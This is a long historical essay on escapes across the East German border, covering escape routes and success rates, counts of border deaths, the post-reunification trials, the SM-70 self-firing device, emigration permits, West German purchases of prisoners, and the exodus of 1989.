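Most people who failed to cross the border were caught before they reached the outer fence. An East German army study counted 4,956 people who tried to cross between January 1974 and November 1979. The police arrested 3,984 of them, about 80%, in the restricted zone. Guards, mines and other defences stopped 743 further in, and 229 got across.

Only about 20% therefore got past the restricted zone, and about 24% of those crossed, for an overall success rate of 4.6%. The police and local informers cut the flow by a factor of five before the expensive part of the border began, and the fences, mines and guards there cut it by another factor of about four.

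These percentages describe a narrow group, because the army probably counted only people who crossed the inner German border itself. In the same six years, the West counted almost 3,900 people coming through the fortifications, 17 times the army's figure, but its total also included escapes in Berlin and people hidden in vehicles. The success rate for all methods was presumably higher.

Others failed before they got near the border. Lüthi's *The Iron Curtain* gives about 75,000 as the best estimate of the number of people arrested between 1961 and 1989 while preparing or attempting to escape. Many had chosen a route through another socialist state, hoping for a weaker fence. Of the 781 suspects in the late-1970s MfS analysis, 65% had planned to leave this way. Most of them were arrested abroad, 250 in Czechoslovakia, 151 in Hungary and 49 elsewhere. These governments practised forced return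 as Finland did, but with less hesitation.

Nobody can count the people whom the border deterred from trying to escape. Lüthi recalls a family friend in her nineties who had lived in East Berlin all her life. She said she would not have gone near the border because everybody knew the guards would shoot.

### Under, over and through

Tunnels avoided the fence and the guards, but digging one usually took a group, which made the work harder to keep secret. In 1964 a group of students and other West Berliners spent about six months digging from a disused bakery on Bernauer Strasse. Their tunnel ran about 145 metres under the Wall and came up in an outdoor toilet behind an East Berlin apartment building. Couriers told people when to come and what password to give at the door. Fifty-seven people crawled through on the nights of 3 and 4 October.

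On the second night two Stasi men turned up, pretended they wanted to fetch a friend, and came back with soldiers. A border guard named Egon Schultz died in the gunfight. East Germany blamed the tunnellers and made him a hero, but the fatal bullets had come from a fellow soldier's rifle.

People could also tunnel out from the East if they had a house close enough to the border. The Brandenburgische Landeszentrale für politische Bildung, a state civic-education office, documents how nine people escaped through a tunnel at Klein Glienicke, near Potsdam, in July 1973. Klein Glienicke was a small piece of East German territory almost surrounded by West Berlin, and few outsiders could enter it.

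The balloon escape needed much less help. Peter Strelzyk and Günter Wetzel, of Thuringia, bought cloth in small amounts in different towns to avoid questions from shop assistants, and sewed it together at home. The Strelzyks' first flight, in July 1979, came down just short of the border. They got home unseen but had to leave the balloon behind, and the Stasi began to look for its makers. The two families hurriedly sewed a larger one. On 16 September all eight of them, four of them children, flew for about half an hour at up to 2,500 metres and landed near Naila in Bavaria.

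The state responded by restricting sales of suitable cloth and registering gas cylinders. To help prevent further attempts, the Stasi also compiled a file on balloons and home-made aircraft, MfS's *Dokumentation spektakulärer Fluchtversuche mit Hilfe von Fluggeräten* (1985). An ingenious method therefore tended to work only a few times. Of 891 people whose methods the Stasi recorded in the early 1980s, 32 had used or planned to use an aircraft, according to MfS.

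Paid escape helpers, the German counterpart of the broker, came closer to offering a regular service. Some had started as idealistic students and later charged to cover their costs, while others worked for profit. Fees in the 1970s often exceeded 10,000 West German marks per person. In 1977, West Germany's highest civil court ruled that a helper could sue a client who did not pay.

Organised helpers preferred to hide people in cars on the roads between West Berlin and West Germany. Under the 1971 agreement on transit traffic, East German officers could search a vehicle only if they had grounds for suspicion. Of the 891 people in the Stasi's figures, 71 had hidden or planned to hide in a vehicle, and 54 of those had dealt with organised helpers. Another 14 had relied on organised helpers to get them out with someone whose status limited the checks, such as a diplomat. The police recorded these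 people mostly because something had gone wrong, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the helpers succeeded.

Paying a smuggler could get a client past the guards, but informers could still expose the plan. The Stasi placed agents among the escape helpers and watched the meeting points, and a client who approached the wrong person might be arrested before seeing the escape car.

### Counting the dead

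The Berlin Wall Foundation's *Victims at the Berlin Wall* counts at least 140 people who died at the Wall between 1961 and 1989. Of these, 101 were trying to escape and eight were guards on duty. The other 31 were neither, and included West Berliners who had strayed too close.

Lüthi's figure for the borders around West Berlin is 159. It differs mainly because he starts counting in October 1949, twelve years before the Wall. He calls all 159 refugees, but his figure probably includes the 140 people on the same list, more than a quarter of whom were not fleeing.

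He also gives 327 deaths at the inner German border, a figure that a research team at Berlin's Free University reached in 2017. Other historians soon disputed it because it included, for example, suicides by guards and deaths only loosely connected to the border. There is no neutral way to decide whether a conscript who shot himself on duty was a victim of the system he was enforcing. One Berlin museum counted 1,841 deaths at all the borders, partly by including such suicides. Staadt called that total "untenable" in The Local.

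Researchers also differ over which causes of death to count. Prosecutors looked for somebody to charge, so they generally left out fugitives who had drowned or fallen. Hertle and Nooke (2011), in *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989*, included those deaths if they could link them to an escape attempt or to the border regime. They checked 575 deaths and suspected cases and accepted 138, a total that has since risen to 140. They excluded 251 travellers who died at Berlin checkpoints, mostly of heart attacks.

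The Stasi falsified records of deaths at the border. In March 1966 guards shot Jörg Hartmann, who was ten, and Lothar Schleusener, who was thirteen, as they tried to cross together. Officials told Jörg's grandmother that he had drowned, and gave Lothar's mother a forged certificate attributing his death to an electric shock near Leipzig. By Hertle and Nooke's count, the authorities lied to relatives or made them keep silent in more than 30 cases.

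About half of the 138 deaths at the Wall happened in its first five years, and only 19 came after 1975. Better fences and alarms let the guards stop people earlier, and fewer people tried. People who tried to escape were always far more likely to go to prison than to die. *Victims of the Wall*, on the city of Berlin's website, reports that well over 100,000 people tried to escape between 1961 and 1988 and more than 600 died, or around one in 170.

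### The trials

After reunification, German prosecutors charged guards first and then the people who had given the orders. One early case concerned Michael-Horst Schmidt, a 20-year-old who climbed a ladder against the Berlin Wall at about 3:15 a.m. on 1 December 1984. Two guards fired 52 rounds at him in five seconds, and one bullet hit him in the back when he already had a hand on top of the Wall. Secrecy rules delayed his arrival at hospital by two hours, and he died there, although prompt treatment would have saved him. Superiors congratulated the guards and regretted only that they had used so much ammunition.

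A Berlin court convicted both men of homicide but suspended their sentences, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in 1992. Other guards received similar treatment. Ingo Heinrich, who in February 1989 killed Chris Gueffroy, the last person shot dead at the Wall, ended up on probation, RFE/RL reported.

The leaders went to prison. Fritz Streletz, a deputy defence minister, received five and a half years; Heinz Kessler, the former defence minister, received seven and a half; and Egon Krenz, East Germany's last communist leader, received six and a half. The courts held that the leaders had killed through others, because no guard could have received the order to fire without decisions they took part in.

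All three complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished them for acts that were legal at the time, which Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. Their argument had a real basis in East German law, which allowed guards to shoot to prevent a serious crime. East German courts treated most escapes at the Wall as serious crimes, and in 1988 the state's highest court and chief prosecutor listed climbing aids, such as a ladder, among the "dangerous methods" that made an illegal crossing serious. Nobody in East Germany had ever stood trial for carrying out the shoot order.

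The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the complaint in March 2001. It started from the text of East German law, which prohibited murder, treated firearms as a last resort and required guards to spare life where possible. That law did not justify killing an unarmed person on a ladder. The leaders had replaced it with secret orders, but the court held that a practice that left the written law without effect could not itself count as "law". The leaders also could not claim that the trials were unforeseeable, since they had created the gap between law and practice themselves. The court added that East Germany had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1974, which protects both life and the freedom to leave, and that keeping in almost an entire population could not be necessary for national security.

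Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached the same result through different reasoning. It accepted that the guards had acted within East German law as the state then understood it, but held that a law permitting such killings was too unjust to be valid. This reasoning reflects more accurately how East Germany worked, but it comes closer to the retroactive punishment the defendants complained of. The European judges avoided that problem by reading the statutes as a decent government would have, although East Germany's courts never read them that way.

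Their reasoning is more convincing for the leaders than for the men in the towers. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against a former guard on the same day in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), but three of the seventeen judges dissented, according to Rudolf's *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany and K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2017). According to a dissenting opinion in the legal database Lexploria, the guard had reluctantly volunteered for three years' service because his father, a professional soldier, insisted. The majority replied in effect that even a young private could not obey an order that so plainly violated human rights. East Germany's own criminal code had contained much the same rule since 1968, and it expressly protected soldiers who refused such an order.

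## The SM-70: a border weapon that fired without a guard

The shoot order depended on guards, who could hesitate, miss on purpose or flee to the West themselves. From 1970 East Germany also used the SM-70, a fragmentation mine that fired without a guard. It was mounted on the outer border fence, on the side facing East Germany. When somebody climbing or cutting the fence disturbed one of its wires, it exploded and drove sharp pieces of metal along the fence. It resembled a spring gun, the wire-triggered firearm that landowners once set against poachers. Germans usually called it a self-firing device, and many people in the West imagined a machine gun that aimed itself.

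Some press accounts trace the idea to an SS officer who in 1942 proposed automatic weapons for concentration camp fences. According to these accounts, the SS never built them, but the Soviets obtained the plans and East Germany later used them. The story rests on journalism rather than archival scholarship, so it is best treated as unproven. Spring guns are centuries old, and East German engineers could have thought of one without SS plans.

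### Where it stood and whom it hit

The border troops installed individual SM-70s in 1970 and began fitting them systematically in early 1972, according to a 2005 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH 2005). By 1976 the devices lined about 250 kilometres of the border with West Germany. Eventually, some 60,000 covered about 440 kilometres, just under a third of its length, mostly on rural stretches where the state expected escapes. The state did not use them at the Berlin Wall, according to *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* in the Stasi archive's online collection (Stasi-Mediathek). Explosions there would have had a large Western audience.

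The leadership knew the device was lethal. In December 1971 senior defence officials discussed a paper reporting that it had fatally injured 75% of the wild animals it hit in trials. The minister pointed out how lethal the weapon was, and Heinz Kessler, then chief of the army's main staff, asked whether it could fire hard rubber balls instead. Erich Honecker, who had become party leader that year, decided to keep the lethal version. This account comes from BGH (1994), the judgment against Kessler and two other members of the National Defence Council.

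That case included four people killed by the SM-70. In January 1973 a 29-year-old man set one off, reached West Germany with severe wounds and died in hospital the next day. In July 1974 a 25-year-old man set off three. Guards came for him twenty minutes later, dragged him away by the legs and loaded him onto a truck, which stood there for about another twenty minutes. He reached hospital almost two hours after the explosions and died the following day. A 28-year-old man died in May 1980 after a month of operations, and a 20-year-old man died at the fence in March 1984.

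The full number of SM-70 deaths is harder to establish, because the Berlin prosecutors counted them together with deaths from ordinary landmines. Hertle and Sälter's *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* gives the prosecutors' combined figure as 33 deaths from August 1961 onward. Over the same period, the prosecutors attributed 50 deaths on the border with West Germany to gunfire or other violence by guards. Mines of both kinds therefore caused about 40% of the killings they could prove there. Mines also injured 253 people, including 101 border soldiers.

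### What it changed for the state

The SM-70 moved the decision to kill from the guard on duty to the people who had ordered and installed it. A wire triggered the weapon, so it needed none of the controls that the army used to make sure conscripts would shoot. Guards had no chance to spare someone by aiming wide, and those who agreed with the policy did not have to look at the person being killed.

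Officers kept some control because they could switch the devices off. But this meant disarming a stretch of fence in advance, so they could not use the switch to spare a particular person whom no one had yet seen. The Berlin court that first tried the leaders reasoned that they had not controlled the killings themselves, because a guard made the final decision to shoot and officers could have turned off the mines. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) disagreed in its 1994 judgment, holding that orders given through such a hierarchy could lead "almost automatically" to the result the leaders wanted. For that court, it made little difference to the leaders' guilt whether a soldier or a mine had done the killing.

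The device should also have let the army post fewer guards per kilometre, but how many it saved is uncertain. The installation cost around 100,000 East German marks per kilometre, and men still had to maintain the fence, respond to explosions and collect the wounded. Hertle and Sälter cite the military rule that a barrier works fully only when sentries and rifle fire cover it. The SM-70 did not stop the man who crossed in January 1973, for example, though it fatally wounded him. Even so, a report to the National Defence Council in September 1977 called it the "most effective" element of the barrier.

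### What it could not do

Guards were supposed to give a warning before aiming at anyone, but the SM-70 fired without warning, at full strength, the first time something moved the wire. It did so regardless of whether the person was armed or would have surrendered. Unlike some remote guns on present-day borders, it had no camera and no operator to decide whether to fire.

Animals, strong wind, snow and falling branches also set it off. In the early years, even a bird landing on a wire could trigger it. Each false alarm used up a device and sent out a patrol, which might find only a dead deer. The 101 injured soldiers are the clearest evidence that the SM-70 fired on people who worked at the border as well as those it was meant to stop, although landmines caused an unknown share of those injuries.

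East Germany's State Borders Act required a guard to weigh whether force was proportionate before he fired. The Berlin court pointed out that nobody makes that judgment when a mine goes off, so a law that permitted some shootings could not justify the SM-70. In BGH (2001), the Federal Court of Justice held that mines were also unlawful when used against people crossing from the West.

### Michael Gartenschläger

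The East German government denied that the devices existed. This was awkward because a hidden weapon can deter only people who have heard of it. The government wanted its citizens to fear the fence without giving foreigners proof of the devices.

Michael Gartenschläger set out to provide the proof. East German police had arrested him at 17, six days after the border closed in August 1961. The prosecution asked for the death penalty, but because of his age the court sentenced him to life imprisonment. He served almost ten years before West Germany paid for his release in 1971. According to the 2005 BGH judgment, the inhuman conditions in prison shaped his wish to expose the East German government. Thomson reported in a 1976 newspaper article, *‘Death strip’ wins one-man war*, that he was also campaigning for the release of his fiancée, who was believed to be in an East German prison.

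On the night of 27 March 1976, Gartenschläger and his helpers set off an SM-70 from a safe distance as a test. At first nobody in the East or the West realised what had happened. On 30 March he came back, took a complete device off the fence from the western side and carried it into West Germany. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi found out about the test only several days later, when it learned that a nearby device was missing. The SM-70 could injure somebody who touched the wire, but without an attentive guard it was of little use against a man who knew where it was and approached from the western side.

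He took the device to the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which published the story in mid-April, and on 23 April he removed a second one from the fence. People in the West had known little about how the weapon worked or what it did, and now West German officials could examine one. East Germany had signed a treaty with West Germany in 1972 and taken part in the Helsinki conference in 1975. It badly wanted other governments to treat it as a respectable state, but now it had been caught lying. The exposure may not have weakened the border, however, since East Germans who heard about it on Western television learned that the fence really could kill them.

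The Stasi also learned from the *Spiegel* article who had taken the first device. Its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered his men to arrest Gartenschläger if he returned and question him about accomplices, or to "annihilate" him if they could not arrest him. A special Stasi company sent about twenty men, and officers switched off the SM-70s along that corner of the fence to protect them. The state needed people for this job because they had to wait for a particular man, recognise him and try to take him alive.

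Gartenschläger, who was 32, arrived with two companions at about 10.30 pm on 30 April. All three were armed. They noticed new searchlights behind the fence, and the other two wanted to leave, but he decided to at least set off a device. Four Stasi men were lying in the dark on the western side of the fence. One of them, who may have been asleep, reached for his gun and knocked it against something. The shooting began a moment later, and a bullet went through Gartenschläger's heart. The men kept firing at him after he fell. Saxony-Anhalt's commissioner for dealing with the legacy of the dictatorship puts the total at about 140 shots in *Die Stasi tötete Gartenschläger, weil er der Welt die Wahrheit zeigen wollte* (2026).

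The Stasi had the body examined anonymously and gave the gunmen medals they were not allowed to wear. After reunification, prosecutors dropped the case against one of the four gunmen, and the courts acquitted the other three. In 2005 the courts also acquitted their company commander. The judges accepted that the plan had included killing Gartenschläger if he could not be caught. But they could not rule out that he had fired first and that the four men had shot back in self-defence. The time limit for prosecuting the order itself had also run out.

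### Why East Germany took the devices down

The National Defence Council decided to install more SM-70s in November 1976, less than seven months after Gartenschläger's death, and again in September 1977, so embarrassment alone was not enough to end their use. The council changed its policy at its meeting on 1 July 1983.

Even then, the defence minister proposed only to move the device from the outer fence to positions further inside East Germany. He gave three practical reasons, which the 1994 BGH judgment quotes. The fence stood only 30 to 50 metres from the border, so people could attack the devices from the West. Fugitives who had set one off could still get over and escape arrest. And Westerners could watch and record the guards recovering the wounded and the dead. Honecker went further, speaking of averting political damage and saying the aim should be a border that could do without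 mines.

On the same day, a group of West German banks granted East Germany a one-billion-mark loan. The country was close to bankruptcy and Western banks had stopped lending to it, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Information über volkswirtschaftlich und sicherheitspolitisch bedeutsame Probleme*. Franz Josef Strauß, the premier of Bavaria, had negotiated the loan with Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, who raised foreign currency for the East German leadership. Many accounts say East Germany removed the SM-70 in return for the loan.

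There is no clear record of such a bargain. In *Milliardenkredite und humanitäre Erleichterungen*, the West German minister of state Philipp Jenninger (1984) denied that the loan was a "deal" in the usual sense, and the East German concessions he discussed concerned travel and family reunification. But both governments had reasons to deny trading money for fewer mines. Even at the time, it was hard to tell what they had agreed. In *Milliardenkredit an die DDR*, a parliamentary question on behalf of the Greens, Verheyen complained of unclear or contradictory statements by Strauß and the government in Bonn. The historian Stephan Kieninger sees the credit as a long-term investment meant to buy freer movement for people, which would be consistent with an unwritten agreement.

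The second credit, of 950 million marks, came in July 1984. It cannot explain the decision, because Honecker had announced the removal on 5 October 1983. At most, it gave him a reason to complete it.

The treaty explanation is weaker. Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Berlin Wall, attributes the removal to a 1980 United Nations convention that forbids using mines and booby-traps against civilians. The convention came into force for East Germany on 2 December 1983. But the defence minister had proposed keeping the devices only five months earlier, so he probably didn't think the treaty ruled them out. The convention's original text was also written for armed conflicts, so it is doubtful that it applied to a peacetime border. And it was already in force when the 20-year-old man died in March 1984. The treaty did give Honecker a respectable public reason for the removal and a convenient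 date for it.

Other defences made the decision possible. According to the 1994 judgment, the state altered the fortifications so that they could work without mines. By the army's figures for the 1970s, police arrested about 80% of would-be escapers in the restricted zone, before they came near the outer fence, so the SM-70 mattered only for the rest.

The leadership probably wanted to be rid of the SM-70 mainly because it hurt the country's reputation, but acted in 1983 mainly because it needed money. The devices had been just as embarrassing in 1976, when the Council ordered more. By 1983 the government needed loans from West Germany, whose citizens were watching the guards carry away the wounded, and it could remove the devices without losing control of the border.

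### Escapes after the removal

The border troops had removed all the SM-70s by the end of 1984 and the landmines by 1 July 1985. Escapes did not rise at first. By the West German count, crossings of the fortifications fell from 228 in 1983 to 160 in 1985. There were 210 in 1986, the first full year without either kind of mine, and the number exceeded the 1983 level only from 1987 on.

These figures include Berlin, which never had SM-70s, so they only roughly show what happened on the stretches where the devices were removed. More people were also leaving with permission by then, so fewer had reason to risk crossing the fence. If the fence had depended on the SM-70, escapes should have started rising before 1987, though the removal could have contributed to the late rise if news of it spread slowly.

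## East Germany: exit permits, paid releases and the collapse of 1989

Most East Germans who left after 1961 did so legally. From 1962 to 1988 the government let about 25,000 people a year emigrate, and Michel and colleagues report that authorised departures outnumbered illegal ones by more than five to one. The fortifications let the government choose who left, because few people dared to leave without permission.

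### Letting opponents go

At first the state mainly let out people it regarded as a burden, such as pensioners and the disabled. In 1971 it began to set out grounds for approval, which also included family reunification and marriage abroad, but kept them secret. It barred police officers, debtors, people who knew state secrets and men who had not done their military service.

In 1976 the government began in earnest to use emigration as a safety valve by letting selected people leave. The interior minister said privately that people with "a hostile, negative attitude" who kept asking to emigrate should be allowed to go. A 1977 order required officials handling such cases to judge whether the applicant's motives were genuine, whether attempts to discipline him had worked, and how other would-be emigrants would react if he got his permit.

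The policy was cheap. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, asked his colleagues why political prisoners should sit in East German jails eating East German food when they could leave. The policy also exposed discontent that informers might have missed. One pastor, who held pacifist services for teenagers and preached about pollution, got his exit permit after five months and thought the authorities preferred him gone.

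Rewarding opposition with exit permits encourages more of it. Somebody who only wants to live in Hamburg has a reason to act like a dissident, and a real dissident can take more risks if the likely result is a permit. The state would then face more protest and lose quiet, useful citizens it wanted to keep.

East Germany's remedy was to punish people for applying to leave. Officials first tried to talk applicants out of it, sometimes by offering better housing or work, and one family withdrew its application as soon as it had a new home. Those who persisted could expect surveillance and interrogation. Many lost their jobs and had to do manual work, and some went to prison, since applying remained technically illegal until 1983. Economists call this screening, because only people who badly want to leave will put up with years of such treatment. They are also the most likely to keep making trouble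 if they have to stay.

Screening did not fully solve the problem, because applicants learned what officials were looking for. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (Lueders 2025) describes applicants who refused to vote, tied white ribbons to their car antennas or repeatedly broke the law to show that they would not give up. The state also had little left to threaten applicants with once they had lost their careers.

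Cuba used a cruder version of the same policy during the Mariel boatlift of 1980, sorting people largely by category over a few months, whereas East Germany reviewed individual files for years. Besides opponents, Cuban officials sent criminals, the mentally ill and the chronically sick to the United States, partly to save the cost of looking after them. Ordinary Cubans could apply only if a relative came from the United States to collect them.

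### What the application files show

Until recently the evidence for this policy was mostly officials' statements and the fact that many emigrants had been dissidents. The latter is weak evidence, because dissidents are also more likely to want to leave. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to know who applied and was turned down.

Michel and colleagues drew their evidence from East Berlin's civilian archive, which held 27,856 files that were open at some point in the 1980s. They sampled 600 at random, in proportion to the number of cases and decisions each year. Of these, 540 were emigration applications, totalling more than 20,000 pages. Research assistants had to read them in the archive and code them by hand because privacy rules forbade copies.

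The researchers classed an applicant as an active opponent if the file recorded public acts such as protesting, joining an opposition group, contacting a Western politician or journalist, or leaving a job or the party for political reasons. They also ranked these acts by how threatening they were and counted how many kinds each person had tried. They considered an applicant punished if the state responded to the application by starting surveillance or imprisoning the applicant.

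The state approved 29% of first applications, and 54% of applicants eventually got out. The main model compares first-time applicants, controlling for age, sex, occupation, year of application and length of file.

| Applicant | Chance of approval | Chance of surveillance or prison |
|---|---|---|
| Active opponent, compared with others | up 12 percentage points | up 15.5 points |
| Opponent using the most threatening methods, compared with non-opponents | up 20 points | up 23 points |
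| Over 60 | just over 60%, against about 25% for younger people | much lower |
| Professional, compared with an unemployed person | down by more than half | down 18 points |

The 12-point increase raised an applicant's chances by about half. Disagreeing with socialism in private made no difference, presumably because it threatened nobody. The effect of active opposition was nearly three times as large among people on their fourth or later application as among first-time applicants, which is what screening should produce. Professionals were punished less than others, perhaps because the state wanted them at work.

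There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The files all come from East Berlin, where dissent mattered most to the leadership. They exclude Prenzlauer Berg, a district known for its dissidents, because the archive had not processed its files. Only about 5% of the applicants were professionals and 7% were over 60, so the results for those two groups rest on a few dozen people each. An applicant's education made no clear difference, which is odd if the state was holding on to skilled people.

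The researchers also counted withdrawn applications as refusals, and officials pressed everybody to withdraw. If opponents were more stubborn, they would have had a higher approval rate even without favourable treatment. The 1976 and 1977 instructions make it likely that officials did favour them, but the 12-point difference probably reflects both favouritism and stubbornness.

### The 1983 reform

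In September 1983 East Germany published an order that gave emigration a legal basis for the first time. The government was under pressure from West Germany, which was supplying badly needed credit, and from the Soviet Union, which hoped for a disarmament agreement and wanted East Germany to sign the final document of a European security conference in Madrid. That document committed governments to decide family reunification cases within six months.

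The order let people with family abroad apply to leave, and applicants cited even very distant relatives. First-time applications rose from an average of 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Departures rose from an average of 32,800 a year to 74,000 in 1984 and 56,900 in 1985. Lueders calculates that about 65,200 more people left in those two years than would have left at the earlier rate.

The leadership hoped that one large release would get rid of its opponents and exhaust the demand to emigrate. To test whether it did, Lueders compared how crime changed after the 1984 wave in counties with above-median emigration that year and in the other counties. He used the chief prosecutor's database, which covers eight years between 1976 and 1989. This method controls for fixed differences between counties and for changes that affected the whole country equally.

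In 1985, attempts to cross the border illegally were about 15% lower in the high-emigration counties than the comparison would predict, and other political offences were nearly 13% lower. But by 1987 border offences had risen sharply, and over the whole period after the wave they were up by more than 200%. Nationally, the number of people involved in such offences rose from about 5,000 a year to more than 13,200.

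Ordinary crime, such as theft and assault, was about 9% lower in the high-emigration counties after the wave, but the difference disappears when Lueders adjusts for population, so it doesn't show that the safety valve worked. A drop in crime caused by emigration would also be a little surprising, given who left. Pensioners and former prisoners together made up half of the emigrants in early 1983, but three-quarters of those who left in early 1984 were of working age, and nearly half were skilled or semi-skilled workers.

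The rise in border offences remains after the adjustment. Lueders finds no sign that stricter policing caused it, and successful escapes rose too. East German figures show escapes rising from about 800 a year before the reform to 2,300 a year between 1984 and 1988. Few of these people can have crossed the fortified border, since even the West counted only 590 crossings there in 1988. Petitions about exit permits also increased by about half in the counties that had lost the most people.

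Lueders suggests two reasons for the new demand. Each emigrant gave friends and relatives a contact in the West, and the neighbours learned what sort of behaviour had earned a permit. An internal government report estimated that every approval produced one or two new applicants. If that was right, the state could never have cleared the backlog by approving applications. The study's data include only three years before the wave, so it is hard to be sure that the two groups of counties had been following the same trend. People may have left certain places in 1984 because discontent there was already growing.

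### Buying prisoners

West Germany paid East Germany to let some people leave. The table gives selected years from Wölbern (2008), *Der Freikauf politischer Häftlinge aus der DDR von 1962/63 bis 1990*. The payments are in millions of West German marks and cover both prisoners and family reunifications.

| Year | Prisoners bought | Family reunifications | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 884 | – | 37.9 |
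| 1970 | 888 | 595 | 50.6 |
| 1977 | 1,475 | 2,886 | 144.0 |
| 1981 | 1,584 | 7,571 | 179.0 |
| 1984 | 2,236 | 29,626 | 388.0 |
| 1985 | 2,669 | 17,315 | 302.0 |
| 1989 | 1,775 | 69,447 | 267.9 |
| Total, 1964–90 | 33,755 | 215,019 | 3,436.8 |

The trade in prisoners began with lawyers and businessmen. Stasi papers listed in the Bundesarchiv's *Dokumente zur Deutschlandpolitik* show that in January 1963 the East Berlin lawyer Wolfgang Vogel reported a businessman's offer to exchange goods for prisoners. By February he was discussing cash, and the plan was to deal with industry representatives and bypass the West German government. At the end of the year, East Germany released eight prisoners for 40,000 marks each, according to Raschka's *Freikauf politischer Haeftlinge 1963 1989* (2003).

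West Germany later paid mostly in goods. The Protestant Church's welfare organisation negotiated on West Germany's behalf, and East Germany's foreign-currency office handled the deliveries. Vogel remained the main go-between. East Germany insisted on secrecy and would have ended the arrangement if West Germany had publicised it.

In 1977 the two sides agreed on a standard price of 96,000 marks. A prisoner could cost much more if he was well educated, had received a long sentence or still had most of it to serve. Not every released prisoner left East Germany, because West Germany soon insisted that prisoners choose where to go. Of the roughly 4,800 people it bought in the 1960s, nearly 2,100 were released into East Germany.

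West German officials knew they were paying a dictatorship for its own citizens. In an interview reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, the diplomat Hans Otto Bräutigam recalled asking Egon Franke, a minister responsible for relations with East Germany, about the practice. Franke, who had spent six years in Nazi prisons and a concentration camp, replied angrily that nobody had bought any prisoners out in those days. Jan Hoesch, who managed the purchases at West Germany's mission in East Berlin, said at a forum reported by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung that East Germany had run the sales as a large business to earn foreign currency.

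Wölbern describes worries in Bonn, the West German capital, that West Germany might open itself to blackmail and that the money would help the East German regime instead of the people. Payment also risked encouraging arrests, since a government that sells prisoners profits from having more of them. The pricing may have made this worse by rewarding long sentences.

It is hard to show that the police arrested people in order to sell them. They hardly needed to, because East Germany imprisoned about 110,000 people for political crimes between 1960 and 1989, more than three times the number it sold. Sales did not rise steadily with the price, and fell to 890 in 1979, two years after the standard price came in. They rose sharply in 1984 and 1985, but applications to leave were surging then, so the increase may have had nothing to do with money.

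There is better evidence that the payments encouraged people to risk arrest. According to Raschka, the head of the Stasi's investigation department had to admit in February 1987 that the payments had largely destroyed the deterrent effect of prison sentences. Someone who had waited years for an exit permit might now get to the West fastest by being caught at the border.

The prisoner sales may also have protected the government from some of its opponents. Steinert and Dworschak (2022) argue in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* that political imprisonment tends to strengthen protest, because inmates meet each other and come out with the standing to lead. A prisoner who went straight to West Germany could make much less use of those contacts or that standing.

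### From Hungary's fence to the Berlin Wall

In 1989 East Germany lost control of emigration because Hungary stopped enforcing East German exit restrictions. In May, Hungary began to take down the alarm fence along its border with Austria. The fence was old and constantly gave false alarms, and Hungarians had little need to evade it because they had been allowed to travel west since the previous year. East Germans could visit Hungary on holiday, and thousands who went that summer stayed.

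Hungary's border with Austria was still closed to East Germans, because guards patrolled it and Hungary had agreed with East Germany not to let them through. On 19 August activists held a "Pan-European Picnic" near Sopron, for which Hungary and Austria were to open a border gate for a few hours. More than 600 East Germans pushed through it into Austria, and the Hungarian officer in charge decided not to use force. Two days later an East German, Kurt-Werner Schulz, was shot dead in a struggle with a guard at the same border.

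On the night of 10–11 September, Hungary suspended its agreement with East Germany and let East Germans leave for Austria. More than 20,000 did so by the end of the month. The fortifications in Germany had not weakened, but East Germans who could reach Hungary could now go round them.

East Germany responded by restricting travel to Hungary, so people climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague instead. By 30 September more than 4,000 were camping there, and the East German leadership agreed to let them go west by train. It insisted that the trains cross East German territory so that it could present the departures as expulsions. More people then filled the embassy. On 3 October the government ended visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia, which left people with almost nowhere to go. The next day, crowds trying to reach the trains fought the police at Dresden's main station.

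Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under such a regime. Each family on the embassy grounds, for example, had come to get itself out, but together they became a crowd that two governments had to negotiate over, and West German television showed them to viewers in the East every evening.

Protests grew at the same time. In early September, people in Leipzig who wanted to leave began chanting "We want out" after Monday prayers. Others answered "We're staying here", which the authorities could take as a threat. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched and the security forces did not shoot. Erich Honecker lost the leadership nine days later. On 1 November his successor, Egon Krenz, reopened the border to Czechoslovakia, which soon let East Germans travel directly to the West.

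On 9 November the party leaders approved new travel rules. They meant to slow departures, because anyone leaving would still have to apply for a passport and obtain Western currency. But Günter Schabowski, the party's spokesman, had not been properly briefed. At a televised press conference that evening he said that, as far as he knew, the rules took effect immediately, and crowds went to the Wall.

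Even then, officials tried to relieve the pressure by letting some people leave for good. According to Michel and colleagues, the commander of one crossing was told to pick out the "more aggressive" people, note their names and let them through with a special stamp that would bar them from returning. This could work only while the crowd was small enough to sort. Shortly before midnight, the officers at Bornholmer Strasse gave up checking papers and opened the barrier.

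### Did exit help the protesters?

Hirschman's original theory that exit weakens protest fits much of East German history fairly well. The emigration of 1984 broke up opposition groups, as the authorities had intended, and in 1989 many activists begged people not to leave. Honecker said he would "not shed a single tear" for those who left.

In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that his earlier theory did not fit the autumn of 1989, when flight and protest grew together. The sociologist Detlef Pollack, who had watched the Leipzig events at close range, had already pointed out the contradiction. In Hirschman's revised account, the departures encouraged some people to demand the same freedom and alarmed others who wanted to stay and reform the country. For this second group, "We're staying here" could mean that they would stay even though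 they did not like it, or that the government would not get rid of them.

The two groups were not always allies. A Berlin newspaper reported in September that they had gone separate ways during a Leipzig demonstration. But they made it harder for the government to find a policy. Letting people go might satisfy the first group while frightening the second, and closing the border again would anger both.

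Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) agrees that exit set off the protests and explains more precisely how. Under heavy surveillance, people who disliked the government could not tell how many others felt the same or when it would be safe to act. The exodus was a public event that they could all respond to at the same time. Pfaff also argues that exit stimulates protest only up to a point, because if too many people leave a place, too few remain to organise anything.

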